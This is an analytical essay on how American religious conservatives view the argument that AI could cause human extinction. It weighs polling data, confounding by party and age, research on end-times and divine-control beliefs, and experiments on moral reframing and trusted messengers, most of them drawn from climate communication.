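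| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | US adults | Does AI pose risks to humanity? (as news outlets paraphrased it) | 61% yes, 22% no, 17% unsure |
| YouGov, September 2025 | 1,101 US adult citizens | Which of these are most likely to cause human extinction? (up to three) | 12% chose robots or AI |
| YouGov, early 2026 | 2,177 US adult citizens | How concerned are you that a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 14% very, 26% somewhat (41% before rounding) |

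Poll results depend heavily on the question asked. In 2023, 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In 2025, only 12% put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, behind nuclear war (51%), climate change (35%), a pandemic (26%) and a religious apocalypse (14%). The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that public fear collapsed. People can be concerned about something they think has a 2% chance of happening, and someone who gives AI a 10% chance will leave it off the list if three other causes seem more likely.

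The 2026 question also never mentions AI. YouGov asked about "a technology", and a respondent could have been thinking of hydrogen bombs or an engineered virus, so the 41% doesn't measure how many Americans fear extinction from AI.

The same survey is more informative about premise 1. About 19% said some technology was already more intelligent than people, and another 46% thought this was likely to happen eventually. Only 23% thought it unlikely. So if most Americans doubt the extinction argument, they probably doubt a later premise.

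Only the Reuters/Ipsos poll compares religious groups. It found that 32% of evangelicals strongly agreed that AI presents risks to humanity, compared with 24% of other Christians (Daily Maverick, 2023). This result, the best available evidence, suggests that evangelicals are not a hard audience for the extinction argument.

However, this isn't very good evidence. It compares evangelicals with other Christians, and secular Americans may have been more worried than either group. The figures cover only strong agreement, so they may partly reflect a greater readiness among evangelicals to hold strong opinions. "Risks to humanity" could also mean mass unemployment. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* describes the same question as one about humanity's future, which sounds more like extinction but need not mean it. The poll is also from May 2023, only six months after ChatGPT's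 release.

None of these polls directly measured whether religious conservatives are less willing than others to believe in AI extinction risk. Barna and Lifeway recorded respondents' religion but didn't ask about extinction. YouGov asked about extinction, but reported its 2025 and 2026 results by categories such as party and age, not by religion. None of these pollsters reported separate results for respondents who were both religious and conservative.

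YouGov may already have most of the data needed to compare biblical literalists' views on extinction with everyone else's. In September 2025 it asked the same 1,101 people whether God exists, whether the Bible is literally true, which party they belonged to and what was likely to cause human extinction. About 28% of them, or some 300 people, took the Bible literally. Anyone with the raw data could easily make the comparison. But with a sample this small, only a gap of about six points or more would stand out from chance, and there would be too few literalists in each party to say much about them separately.

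### Support for regulation

Americans of all kinds want more regulation of AI. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens conducted between 31 March and 2 April, 48% said AI should be much more regulated, 27% said somewhat more, and 4% wanted less.

That last figure limits how many religious conservatives can want less regulation. If they make up a fifth of the population, then even if everyone who wanted less regulation was one of them, four in five religious conservatives would not be asking for less. They might want no change, or be unsure, as 11% of the whole sample were. Someone could also want AI "much more regulated" because of deepfakes or child safety and still oppose an international treaty on superintelligence. On the narrower question of whether the federal government should stop states from passing their own AI laws, 40% were opposed, 31% were in favour and 30%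 were not sure.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked in more detail about AI systems that can feel. They surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024, along with 582 AI researchers. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. Among the public, 66% thought governments should immediately regulate AI systems with subjective experience, while 31% supported a government ban and 41% opposed one. The researchers were much less supportive of both measures.

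Dreksler and colleagues also ran exploratory regressions to see whether religiosity, age, politics and other traits predicted the answers, but left the results out of the main discussion. If religiosity predicted stronger support for regulation or a ban, that would be weak evidence about believers' views on extinction risk, because the extinction argument doesn't require a machine that feels anything. A believer who thinks that only God gives souls might object to trying to build a machine that feels, whether or not it could hurt anybody.

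There may still be a connection. Most of the public, though not most AI researchers, thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Someone who agrees and also believes no machine can have experiences would expect AI to stay worse than humans at those jobs, and so would doubt premise 1. And 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. To these people, an argument about machines that only plan and act may seem to leave out the dangerous part.

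### How party can look like religion

If a future poll finds evangelicals less worried about extinction than other Americans, the difference might have nothing to do with religion. Any comparison between religious and secular Americans is partly a comparison between Republicans and Democrats. In YouGov's September 2025 survey, 82% of Republicans said God definitely exists, against 49% of Democrats, and 46% of Republicans took the Bible literally, against 19% of Democrats.

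YouGov's early 2026 survey makes it possible to work out how much this could matter. It found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned that a technology would end the human race. Leave out independents, and assume that religion has no effect whatsoever, so that a Republican who goes to church is exactly as likely to be concerned as one who doesn't. Then:

- In a group that is 80% Republican, the share concerned is 0.8 × 37 + 0.2 × 46 = 38.8%.
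- In a group that is 40% Republican, it is 0.4 × 37 + 0.6 × 46 = 42.4%.

The heavily Republican group looks 3.6 points less concerned only because of its party mix. The percentages of Republicans are invented, but real ones give a similar result. When Marquette asked in July 2026 how people would vote for Congress, born-again Protestants favoured the Republican by 66% to 27%, and people with no religion favoured the Democrat by 61% to 20%. The same calculation with these figures, excluding everyone who named neither party, gives 39.6% concerned among the born-again and 43.8% among the non-religious. A journalist could easily report that four-point gap as proof that faith makes people complacent.

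A typical poll has too few respondents to reliably detect a gap this small. With 300 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between them is about eight points, and cutting it to four would take roughly 1,200 people per group. So if a poll of ordinary size finds no religious gap, that is also weak evidence that none exists.

The party gap is also unstable. In the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Trump voters agreed that AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Biden voters. With those numbers, the same calculation gives 68% for the group that is 80% Republican and 64% for the other. The same congregation would look four points more worried than its neighbours in 2023 and almost four points less worried in 2026, even if its religious beliefs had not changed.

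The gap may have reversed only because the questions were different. Or people may worry more about technology when the other party is in power, and Biden was president in 2023 and Trump in 2026. In the 2026 survey, half of Republicans trusted the US government to use technology responsibly, against 29% of Democrats. Concern also depends on the type of harm. Democrats were far more concerned than Republicans about technology's effects on the environment (75% against 39%), while Republicans were more concerned about its effects on moral values (75% against 63%). Republicans' answers to the extinction question therefore don't show that they are unconcerned about technology in general.

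Party doesn't explain everything, however. Marquette published answers on AI use by both party and religion, and 29% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats said they did not use AI. From the party mix alone, we would expect born-again Protestants and people with no religion to differ by about four points, but they differed by 19. Something else must account for the rest, and it might be religion. A pollster could test whether the same is true of views on extinction by comparing Republicans who go to church with Republicans who never do.

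### Age, education, trust and dislike of regulation

Age could produce an even larger false gap than party. Barna classified 38% of Gen Z and 34% of Millennials as seeing high risk in AI, but only 17% of Gen X and 6% of Boomers. At those rates, about 12% of a church split evenly between Gen X and Boomers would see high risk, compared with 36% of a church split evenly between Gen Z and Millennials. The two churches might well share the same creed and politics. Many American congregations are older than the population, so a pollster who ignores age could easily attribute to religion a difference caused by age.

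The effect of age depends on which worry about AI is being measured, so the same adjustment for age can't be applied to every poll. In Lifeway's survey, 23% of people aged 65 or over said they were *not* concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 33% of those aged 30 to 49.

In Lifeway's results, concern varied almost as much with education as with theology. Among churchgoers with some college education, 67% were concerned, compared with 56% of those with a bachelor's degree. The gap between people with and without evangelical beliefs was only one point larger. If churchgoers with evangelical beliefs are also less likely to have a degree, some of the apparent effect of their theology is due to education, or to something associated with it, such as the kind of work people do.

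The role of trust in scientists is harder to assess because none of these pollsters reported it alongside religion and fear of AI. Most people cannot check the technical case for extinction, so they have to decide whether to believe the experts who make it. Someone who thinks scientists exaggerated the dangers of climate change or Covid may assume they are exaggerating again. But distrust could also make the argument more persuasive, because the people building advanced AI are scientists too, and a person who thinks scientists are arrogant should find it easy to believe they will lose control of what they build.

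Dislike of regulation most obviously affects premise 5. It may also make people less willing to believe in the danger, if they expect that admitting it will mean accepting a law they hate. However, the old conservative distrust of Washington was not very visible in Marquette's July 2026 poll, in which 21% of born-again Protestants said they could trust the federal government to do what is right most of the time or more, compared with 9% of people with no religion. Most people in both groups were distrustful, and the difference may vanish once a Democrat is president again. For now, evangelicals might be easier than atheists to persuade to support a federal law signed by a Republican.

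Adjusting for all these things at once could make religion look less important than it is. Some people vote Republican because of what their church teaches about abortion, and some distrust scientists because of what their church teaches about evolution. For them, religion affects opinion partly through party and distrust, so adjusting for those removes some of religion's effect. Adjusting for age is safer because religion doesn't change a person's age.

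The right correction also depends on what the pollster wants to know. An advocate deciding whether to visit a church mainly needs to know how worried its members are, but one deciding what to say there also needs to know why. If members doubt the danger because they are Republicans, a Republican senator might persuade them and a verse from Genesis is unlikely to, but the senator would not persuade members who think God would not allow it. Researchers have tested that belief more directly, though mostly on dangers other than AI.

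## Does belief in divine control or the end times lower concern?

People who predict that religious conservatives will dismiss the extinction argument usually have in mind either belief in divine control or belief in the end times. The two are easy to confuse, but they could affect concern in opposite ways. Someone who expects the end within their lifetime may find it plausible that AI could kill everyone, while someone who trusts God to keep humanity alive may find the idea silly.

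### Five beliefs about the end of the world

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, measured such beliefs separately and compared them with people's reactions to global risks, including AI. They first developed a 25-item questionnaire, the End of World Beliefs Scale, through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. In mid-2025 they gave it to 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical, Jewish, Muslim or not religious. They preregistered this main study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

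The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of risk taken from the World Economic Forum: economic (such as a debt crisis), environmental (such as natural disasters), geopolitical (such as nuclear war), societal (such as a pandemic) and technological. The technological risks included AI and disinformation, according to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026).

Participants said how severe they thought their assigned risk was, how much of its harm they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), these measures included devoting 10% of US GDP to the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government.

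| Dimension of the scale | What it measures | How people who scored high responded to the risks |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Rated the risk as more severe and gave more support to extreme measures |
| Anthropogenic causality | Whether humans will cause it | Rated the risk as more severe |
| Theogenic causality | Whether God or another supernatural force will cause it | Gave less support to extreme measures |
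| Personal control | How much influence the person has over it | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme measures |
| Emotional valence | Whether it will ultimately be good or bad (high means good) | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme measures |

People who expected the end soon were more worried than others. The pessimists' best evidence is that people who expected God to cause the end were less willing to support extreme measures. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the patterns held after the researchers adjusted for political conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

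These links may not be causal, because the researchers randomised the risks but not the beliefs. Some other trait might lead people both to attribute the end of the world to God and to dislike drastic government action.

The measures were also drastic. Ten per cent of US GDP is roughly $3 trillion a year, and someone who rejects martial law or a coup might still support a law requiring AI companies to get a licence. The finding therefore doesn't show whether people who expect God to cause the end would oppose the kinds of law anyone is likely to propose.

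The size of the effect is hard to determine. StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. If one belief accounted for all of the 15%, its correlation with perceived severity would be about 0.39, which is fairly strong for a survey of attitudes. But the 15% is for end-of-world beliefs as a whole. Neither percentage measures support for extreme measures, where belief in a God-caused end made a difference.

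StudyFinds also claims that the beliefs predicted reactions to risk better than political affiliation did. The figure it cites for comparison, that conservatism explained less than 6% of the variation, does not support this because it describes variation in the beliefs, not in reactions to risk.

### A puzzle about people who welcome the end

People who expected a good outcome understandably tolerated more risk. But they also gave more support to extreme measures against it, which puzzled the researchers, who suspected ideological extremism. Adjusting for fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not change the result.

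In his interview with DW, Billet suggested that people who see a role for themselves in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia after it, can bear threats that distress other people. This would explain why they tolerate the threats, but not why they support the measures against them. Perhaps the measures appeal to them partly for reasons unrelated to the threats. Someone who hopes a corrupt order will give way to a better one might like the idea of overthrowing the government whether or not it would do anything about pandemics.

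Evangelicals scored higher than the other Christian groups on closeness, on God's role and on expecting a good outcome. Closeness and expecting a good outcome went with more support for extreme measures, while God's role went with less. The result for God's role therefore doesn't show on its own that evangelicals as a group are less willing to act. Muslims had the highest average scores on all five dimensions, and their willingness to act is even harder to predict.

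Participants of every religious background also tended to agree that humans play an important part in humanity's fate, and Billet says in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* that this was as true of religious people as of others. The scale measures human and divine causes separately, so a person can score high on both, as a Christian who thinks God works through human actions probably would.

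### How much of this applies to AI

The study split 1,409 people across five kinds of risk, so only about 280 answered questions about technology, an average of about 47 per religious group. A correlation has to reach about 0.12 to stand out from chance among 280 people and about 0.29 among 47, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between evangelicals' beliefs and their views on technology. The general results combine all five risks, so they apply to AI only if people react to it much as they do to debt crises and nuclear war.

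Disinformation is another complication, since people don't expect it to cause human extinction. A participant with disinformation in mind could have rated the technological risk as severe, and even wanted strong measures against it, without considering superintelligence.

People also mean different things by the "end of the world". Billet told DW that some mean human extinction, others mean that civilisation will collapse or be transformed, and others imagine a comet destroying the planet. Nearly a third of the American sample thought the world would end within their lifetime, but some of them were presumably expecting Christ's return and a restored Earth rather than the human extinction Yudkowsky warns of.

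Five older studies by the psychologist Uri Lifshin and his colleagues, reported by PsyPost, did address human extinction. They tested how belief in an immortal soul affects reactions to end-of-the-world scenarios. In the first two, people who firmly believed in a soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity than people who did not. Lifshin suggested that the belief protects them psychologically, which makes the forecast easier to accept.

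If this carries over to AI, religious listeners may be quicker than atheists to accept premise 4, that loss of control could kill everyone. But they might accept it because it troubles them less, and an advocate could mistake their calm for agreement that something must be done. In the other three studies, the researchers prompted thoughts of symbolic immortality, the sense of living on through things like descendants or work. Believers in a soul then became more resistant to evidence that humanity would end. Talking about grandchildren to make people care about extinction may therefore also make it harder for some of them to believe in.

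### Time horizons and the Second Coming

Climate change is the best-studied parallel. To explain Americans' tepid support for government action on global warming, Barker and Bearce (2013) proposed in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance* that people who expect society to end sooner see less point in making sacrifices now for later benefits. They estimated that belief in the Second Coming reduced the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act "by more than 12 percent", as quoted in Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*

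Critics objected to how this portrayed believers. Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* called it absurd to conclude that people who expect Jesus to return don't care about environmental devastation. That conclusion goes further than the estimate supports, since someone who agrees, but not strongly, that the government should act may still care a good deal. Religion Dispatches questioned the causal explanation and pointed out that people had mistrusted these believers' intentions for decades before the study.

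A more serious problem is that belief in the Second Coming is a poor measure of how long somebody expects the world to last. When Pew Research Center surveyed 10,156 American adults in April 2022, 55% said Jesus would return someday, but only 10% thought he would definitely or probably do so in their lifetime. Even among evangelicals, only 21% thought so, and 50% were not sure. The measure therefore counts believers who expect the world to last for decades, such as a Catholic who recites the creed every Sunday and is saving for her grandchildren's education.

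The belief also overlaps heavily with party, so its effect is difficult to separate from that of party. The Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ, 2013) quotes Barker and Bearce as finding that 76% of Republicans in their 2006 sample held the belief.

### End-times belief and party

Pew's survey came closer to measuring the expectation of a near end by asking whether "we are living in the end times", and 39% said yes. *How Religion Intersects With Americans' Views on the Environment* (Alper, 2022) reports that 51% of those who said yes called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62% of those who said no. The share who did was 40% among the 14% of Americans who also believed that Jesus will return and that the world will get worse until he does, a view called premillennialism. Still, two-thirds of the premillennialists thought climate change was at least somewhat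 serious.

These gaps seem to support Barker and Bearce, but party differences could also produce them. Alper reports that 83% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans, including people who lean toward each party, considered climate change extremely or very serious. Given that 58-point gap, party alone could explain the whole 11-point difference if end-times believers were only about 19 points more Republican than other people. To explain the premillennialists' gap, they would need to be about 38 points more Republican. Pew found that end-times belief was more common among Republicans.

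Black Protestants help separate the effect of end-times belief from that of party politics, because most of them vote Democratic. In Pew's survey, 76% of them said we are living in the end times, compared with 63% of evangelicals. Yet 68% of Black Protestants called climate change extremely or very serious, twice the share of evangelicals. Believing that the end is near evidently doesn't prevent people from taking a threat seriously. Premillennialism in particular could still lower concern, since 44% of evangelicals hold that belief and only 27% of Black Protestants do.

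Alper also estimated the effect of each trait with the others held constant. Republicans were 54 points less likely than Democrats to consider climate change extremely or very serious. Evangelicals were only 5 points less likely than people with no religion, and highly religious people 10 points less likely than the least religious.

Religion may still matter more among Republicans than those averages suggest. Among Republicans, 17% of evangelicals and 34% of people with no religion considered the problem extremely or very serious. Among Democrats, the figures were 78% and 86%. Religion therefore seems to make more difference among Republicans than among Democrats, although these comparisons do not adjust for age or education.

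This may explain why researchers disagree. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study of climate attitudes, describes the evidence on end-times belief as mixed. It cites research on young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal and not only as destruction.

Pew's result also seems to contradict Billet and colleagues, who found that people who expected the end soon rated risks as more severe. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. Billet and colleagues measured how near people thought the end was separately from their beliefs about God's role, and asked about five kinds of risk. Pew asked about "the end times," a religious phrase that suggests both a near end and a divine plan, and compared the answers with views on one unusually partisan issue.

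### "God would not allow it"

Belief in divine control is more directly connected to low concern. Pew asked people who thought climate change was not a serious problem to explain why. Among evangelicals, 38% thought it was not serious, and about three-quarters of that group (29% of all evangelicals) said that God is in control of the climate. People could give several reasons, and even more of the unconcerned evangelicals said that there were much bigger problems in the world, so some may have cited God's control to defend a view they already held.

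Kane and Perry (2024), in *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth’s Future Saps Their Concern*, report two studies that tested whether belief in divine control itself affects concern. They had noticed that politicians appeal to this belief. In 2017 Tim Walberg, a Republican congressman from Michigan, told a town hall that if climate change was a real problem, God could take care of it.

Kane and Perry began with a national PRRI survey of over 5,300 Americans, which included the statement "God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth". The more strongly people agreed with it, the less likely they were to call climate change a major crisis, accept that humans cause it, or back policies against it. This remained true after adjusting for religious, political and demographic characteristics.

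They then ran an experiment on over 3,300 American adults, randomly assigning each to one of three groups:

- One group read an invented article reporting a consensus among religious scholars that God, not human beings, controls the Earth's future.
- Another read an almost identical article in which the scholars agreed that human beings, not God, control it.
- A control group read nothing.

People who read that God was in control were less likely to consider climate change a major problem or crisis, or to think it called for a change of policy, than people who read that humans were in control. They were also less likely to request climate information from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government agency. This last result is valuable because it measures behavior rather than stated opinion.

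Because Kane and Perry assigned the articles at random, party and upbringing cannot explain the difference. But a gap between two articles can arise because one lowers concern, because the other raises it, or both. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50% of the control group had called climate change a crisis, compared with 47% of the God group and 56% of the human group. The gap between the articles would be nine points, but the article about God would account for only three of them. Kane and Perry say that the article about human control did have the stronger influence, although the title of their post emphasises the effect of the article about God.

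The two articles also treated God's control and human control as alternatives, which many believers would reject. A Presbyterian who thinks God ordinarily works through human actions would see no conflict between God's control and human responsibility. Few pastors would tell a congregation that humans control the future and God does not. Kane and Perry did not test a third article saying that God is in control and expects people to act.

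Another limitation of their survey question for AI is that it is about the Earth. A superintelligence could kill every human and leave the planet intact. Most people who believe that God would protect the Earth probably think he would protect humanity too, but their agreement with the statement doesn't show that.

The British Psychological Society describes a separate study of American Christians in which belief in climate change predicted their intention to act on it, but less strongly among those who thought of God as controlling. If the same is true of AI, an advocate could convince a congregation of premises 1 to 4 and still get less help than the congregation's level of belief would suggest.

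### Whether people choose the theology that suits them

Religious beliefs may be less fixed than this section has so far assumed in treating attitudes to risk as their result. Djupe and Burge write in *Divine attribution?* that after five decades of research, scholars still agree little about how religion relates to environmental attitudes. They argue that beliefs such as human mastery over nature are less stable than researchers had assumed, and that earlier studies generally ignored people's secular beliefs about environmental problems.

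Polls show the same instability. In PRRI's *Survey* of religion and climate change, 35% of Americans agreed that the severity of recent natural disasters was evidence of the end times, down from 49% in 2014. Rienstra, who writes about faith and the climate, reports a decline over the same period in the belief that God will not allow humans to destroy the Earth. Official doctrine changed little in those years. Some people may have adjusted what they said about God to fit what they thought about the climate. If so, a correlation between the two would exaggerate the influence of theology.

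PRRI's figures also show why secular beliefs matter. Among white evangelicals, 62% saw the severity of natural disasters as a sign of the end times, but only 31% believed that humans cause climate change, so many must think the disasters are severe without blaming human activity. An advocate who described even worse disasters would not address their disagreement about the cause.

### Why climate may be a misleading guide to AI

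The most important difference between climate change and AI is partisanship. Kane and Perry note that since 2009 Democrats have become much more concerned about climate change while Republicans have become slightly less so. Opinion on AI is less divided. In YouGov's early 2026 survey, Democrats were only 9 points more likely than Republicans to be concerned that a technology would end the human race, whereas Pew found a 58-point gap on climate. If one congregation is 40 points more Republican than another, party alone would lower its share of concerned members by about 23 points on climate change but by less than 4 points on technology ending the human race. Much of the resistance that looks religious on climate may therefore be absent on AI, at least until the parties take opposing sides.

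Climate policy also threatens things that many evangelicals value. Two-thirds of evangelicals told Pew that stricter environmental laws cost too many jobs and hurt the economy, and 56% thought it extremely or very likely that the country would overreact to climate change with unnecessary regulations. A limit on the most powerful AI systems would first affect a handful of companies, and might even look like a way to protect jobs. But a treaty that covered everyone's computers would raise the same objections as climate policy.

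Billet and colleagues found that people who expected humans to cause the end of the world rated global risks as more severe. This should make AI an easier subject than climate, because AI is clearly made by humans, whereas most evangelicals deny that humans are warming the planet.

Belief in divine control might reduce concern about AI extinction more than it reduces concern about climate change, because extinction may be harder to reconcile with trust that God will preserve humanity. In most climate warnings, some people survive, so believers can accept them and keep that trust.

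Finally, some believers may see AI as a rival to God. Most of the practising Christians Barna surveyed worried that AI would begin to replace God, a worry that climate change probably doesn't raise. A Christian who regards superintelligence as a false god has a reason to oppose it that doesn't depend on forecasts. It is unclear whether this would lead to support for prevention. It could even reduce support, because in the Bible God defeats his rivals.

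## Experiments on tailored messages and trusted messengers

Kane and Perry's test of articles about divine control was a message experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to different messages and compare their answers. Most such experiments measure what people say a few minutes after seeing a message once, under conditions very different from those of a campaign. Researchers usually pay the participants to read to the end, nobody argues with them afterwards, and researchers rarely survey them again a month later. An advocate therefore can't use the results to predict how many people in a congregation will change their minds.

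Tailoring means choosing arguments, language or speakers to fit a particular audience. One method is moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy by appealing to moral values the audience already holds. Another is to use a trusted messenger, a speaker whom the audience regards as one of its own or as an authority. Much of the research on both methods concerns the environment.

### How moral reframing works

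The technique comes from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals tend to give more weight than conservatives to harm and fairness. Conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, which psychologists call the binding values. Reframing then takes four steps:

1. Find out which values the audience holds more strongly than other people do.
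2. Find out which values the usual argument appeals to.
3. If they don't match, rewrite the argument around the audience's values and leave the policy as it is.
4. Randomly assign people to read the old version or the new one, and compare their support.

The usual extinction argument appeals to harm, since its main point is that everyone would die. An advocate could instead appeal to loyalty by accusing a few companies of gambling with the country, or to purity by calling it a desecration to set machines above creatures made in God's image.

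In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (2013), Feinberg and Willer had coders who did not know the hypothesis rate 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces about the environment. Both appealed to harm more than to any other value. They then randomly assigned 308 people to read one of three texts. The first described the damage humans do to the environment and urged readers to care for it. The second described how contaminated the environment had become and urged readers to purify it, with pictures that included a person drinking dirty water. The third was a history of neckties.

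Among more conservative participants, those who read the purity text scored 0.60 points higher on a scale of pro-environmental attitudes than those who read the harm text, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. They also expressed more belief in global warming than either of the other groups. Their support for environmental laws was clearly higher than the harm group's, but the difference from the necktie group could have been due to chance (p = .07). Liberals answered much the same whatever they read, so the gap in attitudes between liberals and conservatives almost disappeared in the purity group. Disgust seemed to explain part of the effect.

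Feinberg and Willer recruited through Craigslist, a classified-ads website, and their sample leaned left, averaging 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). By "more conservative" they meant one standard deviation above that average, or about 4.4, which is just above the scale's midpoint of 4. The result therefore applies to people whom many Republicans would consider moderates, and Feinberg and Willer reported no separate results for religious people.

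### Did the result hold up?

Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden (2016) tested a patriotic environmental message in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*. According to Kim, Hammond and Milfont's *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* (2023), one message told readers to take pride in the American tradition of civic duty and take responsibility for "the land you call home", while the other asked them to help reduce harm to the environment. The patriotic message narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives on climate attitudes, intentions to conserve and donations. OSU-Cascades' announcement, *Framing discourse around conservative values shifts climate change attitudes*, stated confidently that attitudes change when people reframe an issue to include more values.

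Later researchers have had trouble repeating this. Kim and colleagues mention an unpublished preregistered attempt from 2018 that failed. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) reports two studies in which appeals to conservative values did not close the gap in attitudes or intentions.

Kim and colleagues also ran their own test, on 705 American adults in February 2021. They wrote separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity, and checked with another 96 people that readers could tell which value each message expressed. They then compared the three with a plain message about protecting the environment. None of the three narrowed the political gap in intentions to take steps such as recycling and saving energy more than the plain message did. Nor did any of them make conservatives relatively more willing to receive information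 about protecting the environment.

This was a harder test than Feinberg and Willer's, because its comparison text also argued for protecting the environment, whereas theirs was a history of neckties. But the result is less conclusive than it sounds, because only about 215 of the participants were conservative, about 54 per message. Among people who read the plain message, the most conservative scored about 0.9 points below the most liberal on a seven-point scale of intentions. Within the study's margin of error, the purity message could have narrowed that gap by almost 0.5 points or widened it by more than that.

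Other replications have had more positive results. In Turkey, Cavdar, Tepe and colleagues (2025) tested care and sanctity messages on 699 people. The sanctity message made conservatives more favourable to the environment, while the care message had no significant effect. This is one of the few hints that the technique could work in a mostly Muslim country, although Turkish conservatives are not necessarily devout.

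A much larger American study, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Vlasceanu and colleagues, 2026), also had a favourable result. It tested 17 messages about climate advocacy on 31,324 people, and a purity message was among the most effective. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), this message got Republicans to take financial actions, such as donating and committing to divestment. Feinberg and Willer helped to write it. It called America's landscapes pure and sacred and dwelt on what the country could lose. Because it combined purity, patriotism and loss, the result doesn't show which of them worked.

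That study deserves more weight than the smaller ones because of its size and because it measured more than opinions. Its most consistently effective message was that collective action had worked before and that taking part would make people feel good and connected, which has little to do with conservative values. A church is well placed to make that appeal and doesn't need theology to do it.

### What happens when the advocate guesses wrong

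Moral reframing relies on a generalisation about what conservatives value. In the preprint *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 3,455 people and found that care and compassion was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives. Climate messages that matched a person's actual top value modestly raised concern and support for policy across the political spectrum. Among moderates and conservatives, messages based on a wrong guess about that value backfired.

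*Green and Good?* (2024), a preregistered test of five moral frames on 715 American adults, found no benefit from matching, though a mismatch made people rate the message as less effective. The review *Framing Morality* is more positive about matching, but it also found studies in which arguments with no moral appeal persuaded people as well as moral ones or better. In other studies, moral framing put off people who knew little about the subject or whose ideology made them resistant.

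These results should worry an advocate who plans to talk to evangelicals about purity and authority based on a theory that they care about these values. A grandmother at a Baptist church may mostly want her grandchildren to live, in which case the usual argument about harm already suits her. It would take little effort to ask a few members of the congregation beforehand what matters to them.

Even a good match will probably have a small effect. The Climate Advocacy Lab, which summarises research for campaigners, reports that the average climate message changes the mind of about one person in 43 (2.3 percentage points). This figure measures the effect of a message, not the extra effect of tailoring it.

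### Religious arguments and religious speakers

Purity and patriotism are not specifically religious values, since an atheist can hold both. Feinberg and Willer thought their results might help explain why some conservative Christian groups had taken up environmental causes, since those groups see pollution as a desecration of God's creation. They suggested that a stewardship argument might persuade religious people, but did not test this. Some campaigners already supported the idea. McCright and colleagues (2016) quote advice from 2008 to fit the frame to each audience's values, such as saving money for one group and moral stewardship for another.

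In *A Social Identity Approach to Engaging Christians in the Issue of Climate Change*, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) found that American Christians became more favourable to environmental protection after a message presented it as a moral and religious concern for Christians. This is encouraging for arguing about AI risk in religious terms. But a message about the environment can remind Christians of stewardship, and they have no equally familiar doctrine about machines that humans might lose control of.

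The best-known attempt to use a trusted messenger on climate is that of Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical climate scientist. Researchers surveyed students at American evangelical colleges before and after they heard her lecture, and found them more convinced afterwards that humans were changing the climate. The lecture combined her science, her theology and her standing as a fellow believer, so any or all of these could have caused the change. Finding out whether her standing mattered would require comparing her lecture with the same one given by an outsider.

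Religious authorities can also fail to persuade. In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical (a papal letter) that called for action on climate change. Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, surveyed more than 2,700 Americans before and after it appeared. They found no general rise in concern, and opinion was more polarised among people who had heard of the encyclical than among those who had not. Conservative Catholics, whose Pope now disagreed with their political allies, tended to resolve the conflict by giving him less credibility on climate change.

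Li and colleagues could not randomly assign who heard about the encyclical, so some of the polarisation may have existed beforehand. People who follow the news closely are more likely both to hear of a papal letter and to hold firm partisan views. Schuldt and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by showing a picture of the Pope to some Americans and not to others. Those who saw it were more likely to call climate change a moral issue, although people can hold that view without wanting a new law.

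The encyclical's reception suggests that believers do not simply take their opinions from religious leaders, and that they may trust a leader less when he contradicts their party. American conservatives had a settled position on climate change by 2015, but they do not yet have one on AI extinction risk. A bishop or pastor who speaks about AI now is therefore less likely to lose the audience's trust than one who waits until a party has taken a position.

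The evidence on whether conservative speakers are better at persuading conservatives is mixed, as it is for religious speakers. Kim and colleagues cite two studies in which matching the speaker to the audience's politics appeared to help and two that did not support this. The speaker's effect is also hard to separate from the argument's. Feinberg and Willer admit that conservatives who read the purity text may have assumed that a conservative wrote it. If so, the text worked partly by suggesting a trusted messenger, and it might have failed if readers had known that it came from a Berkeley sociologist.

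### Tests of AI messages

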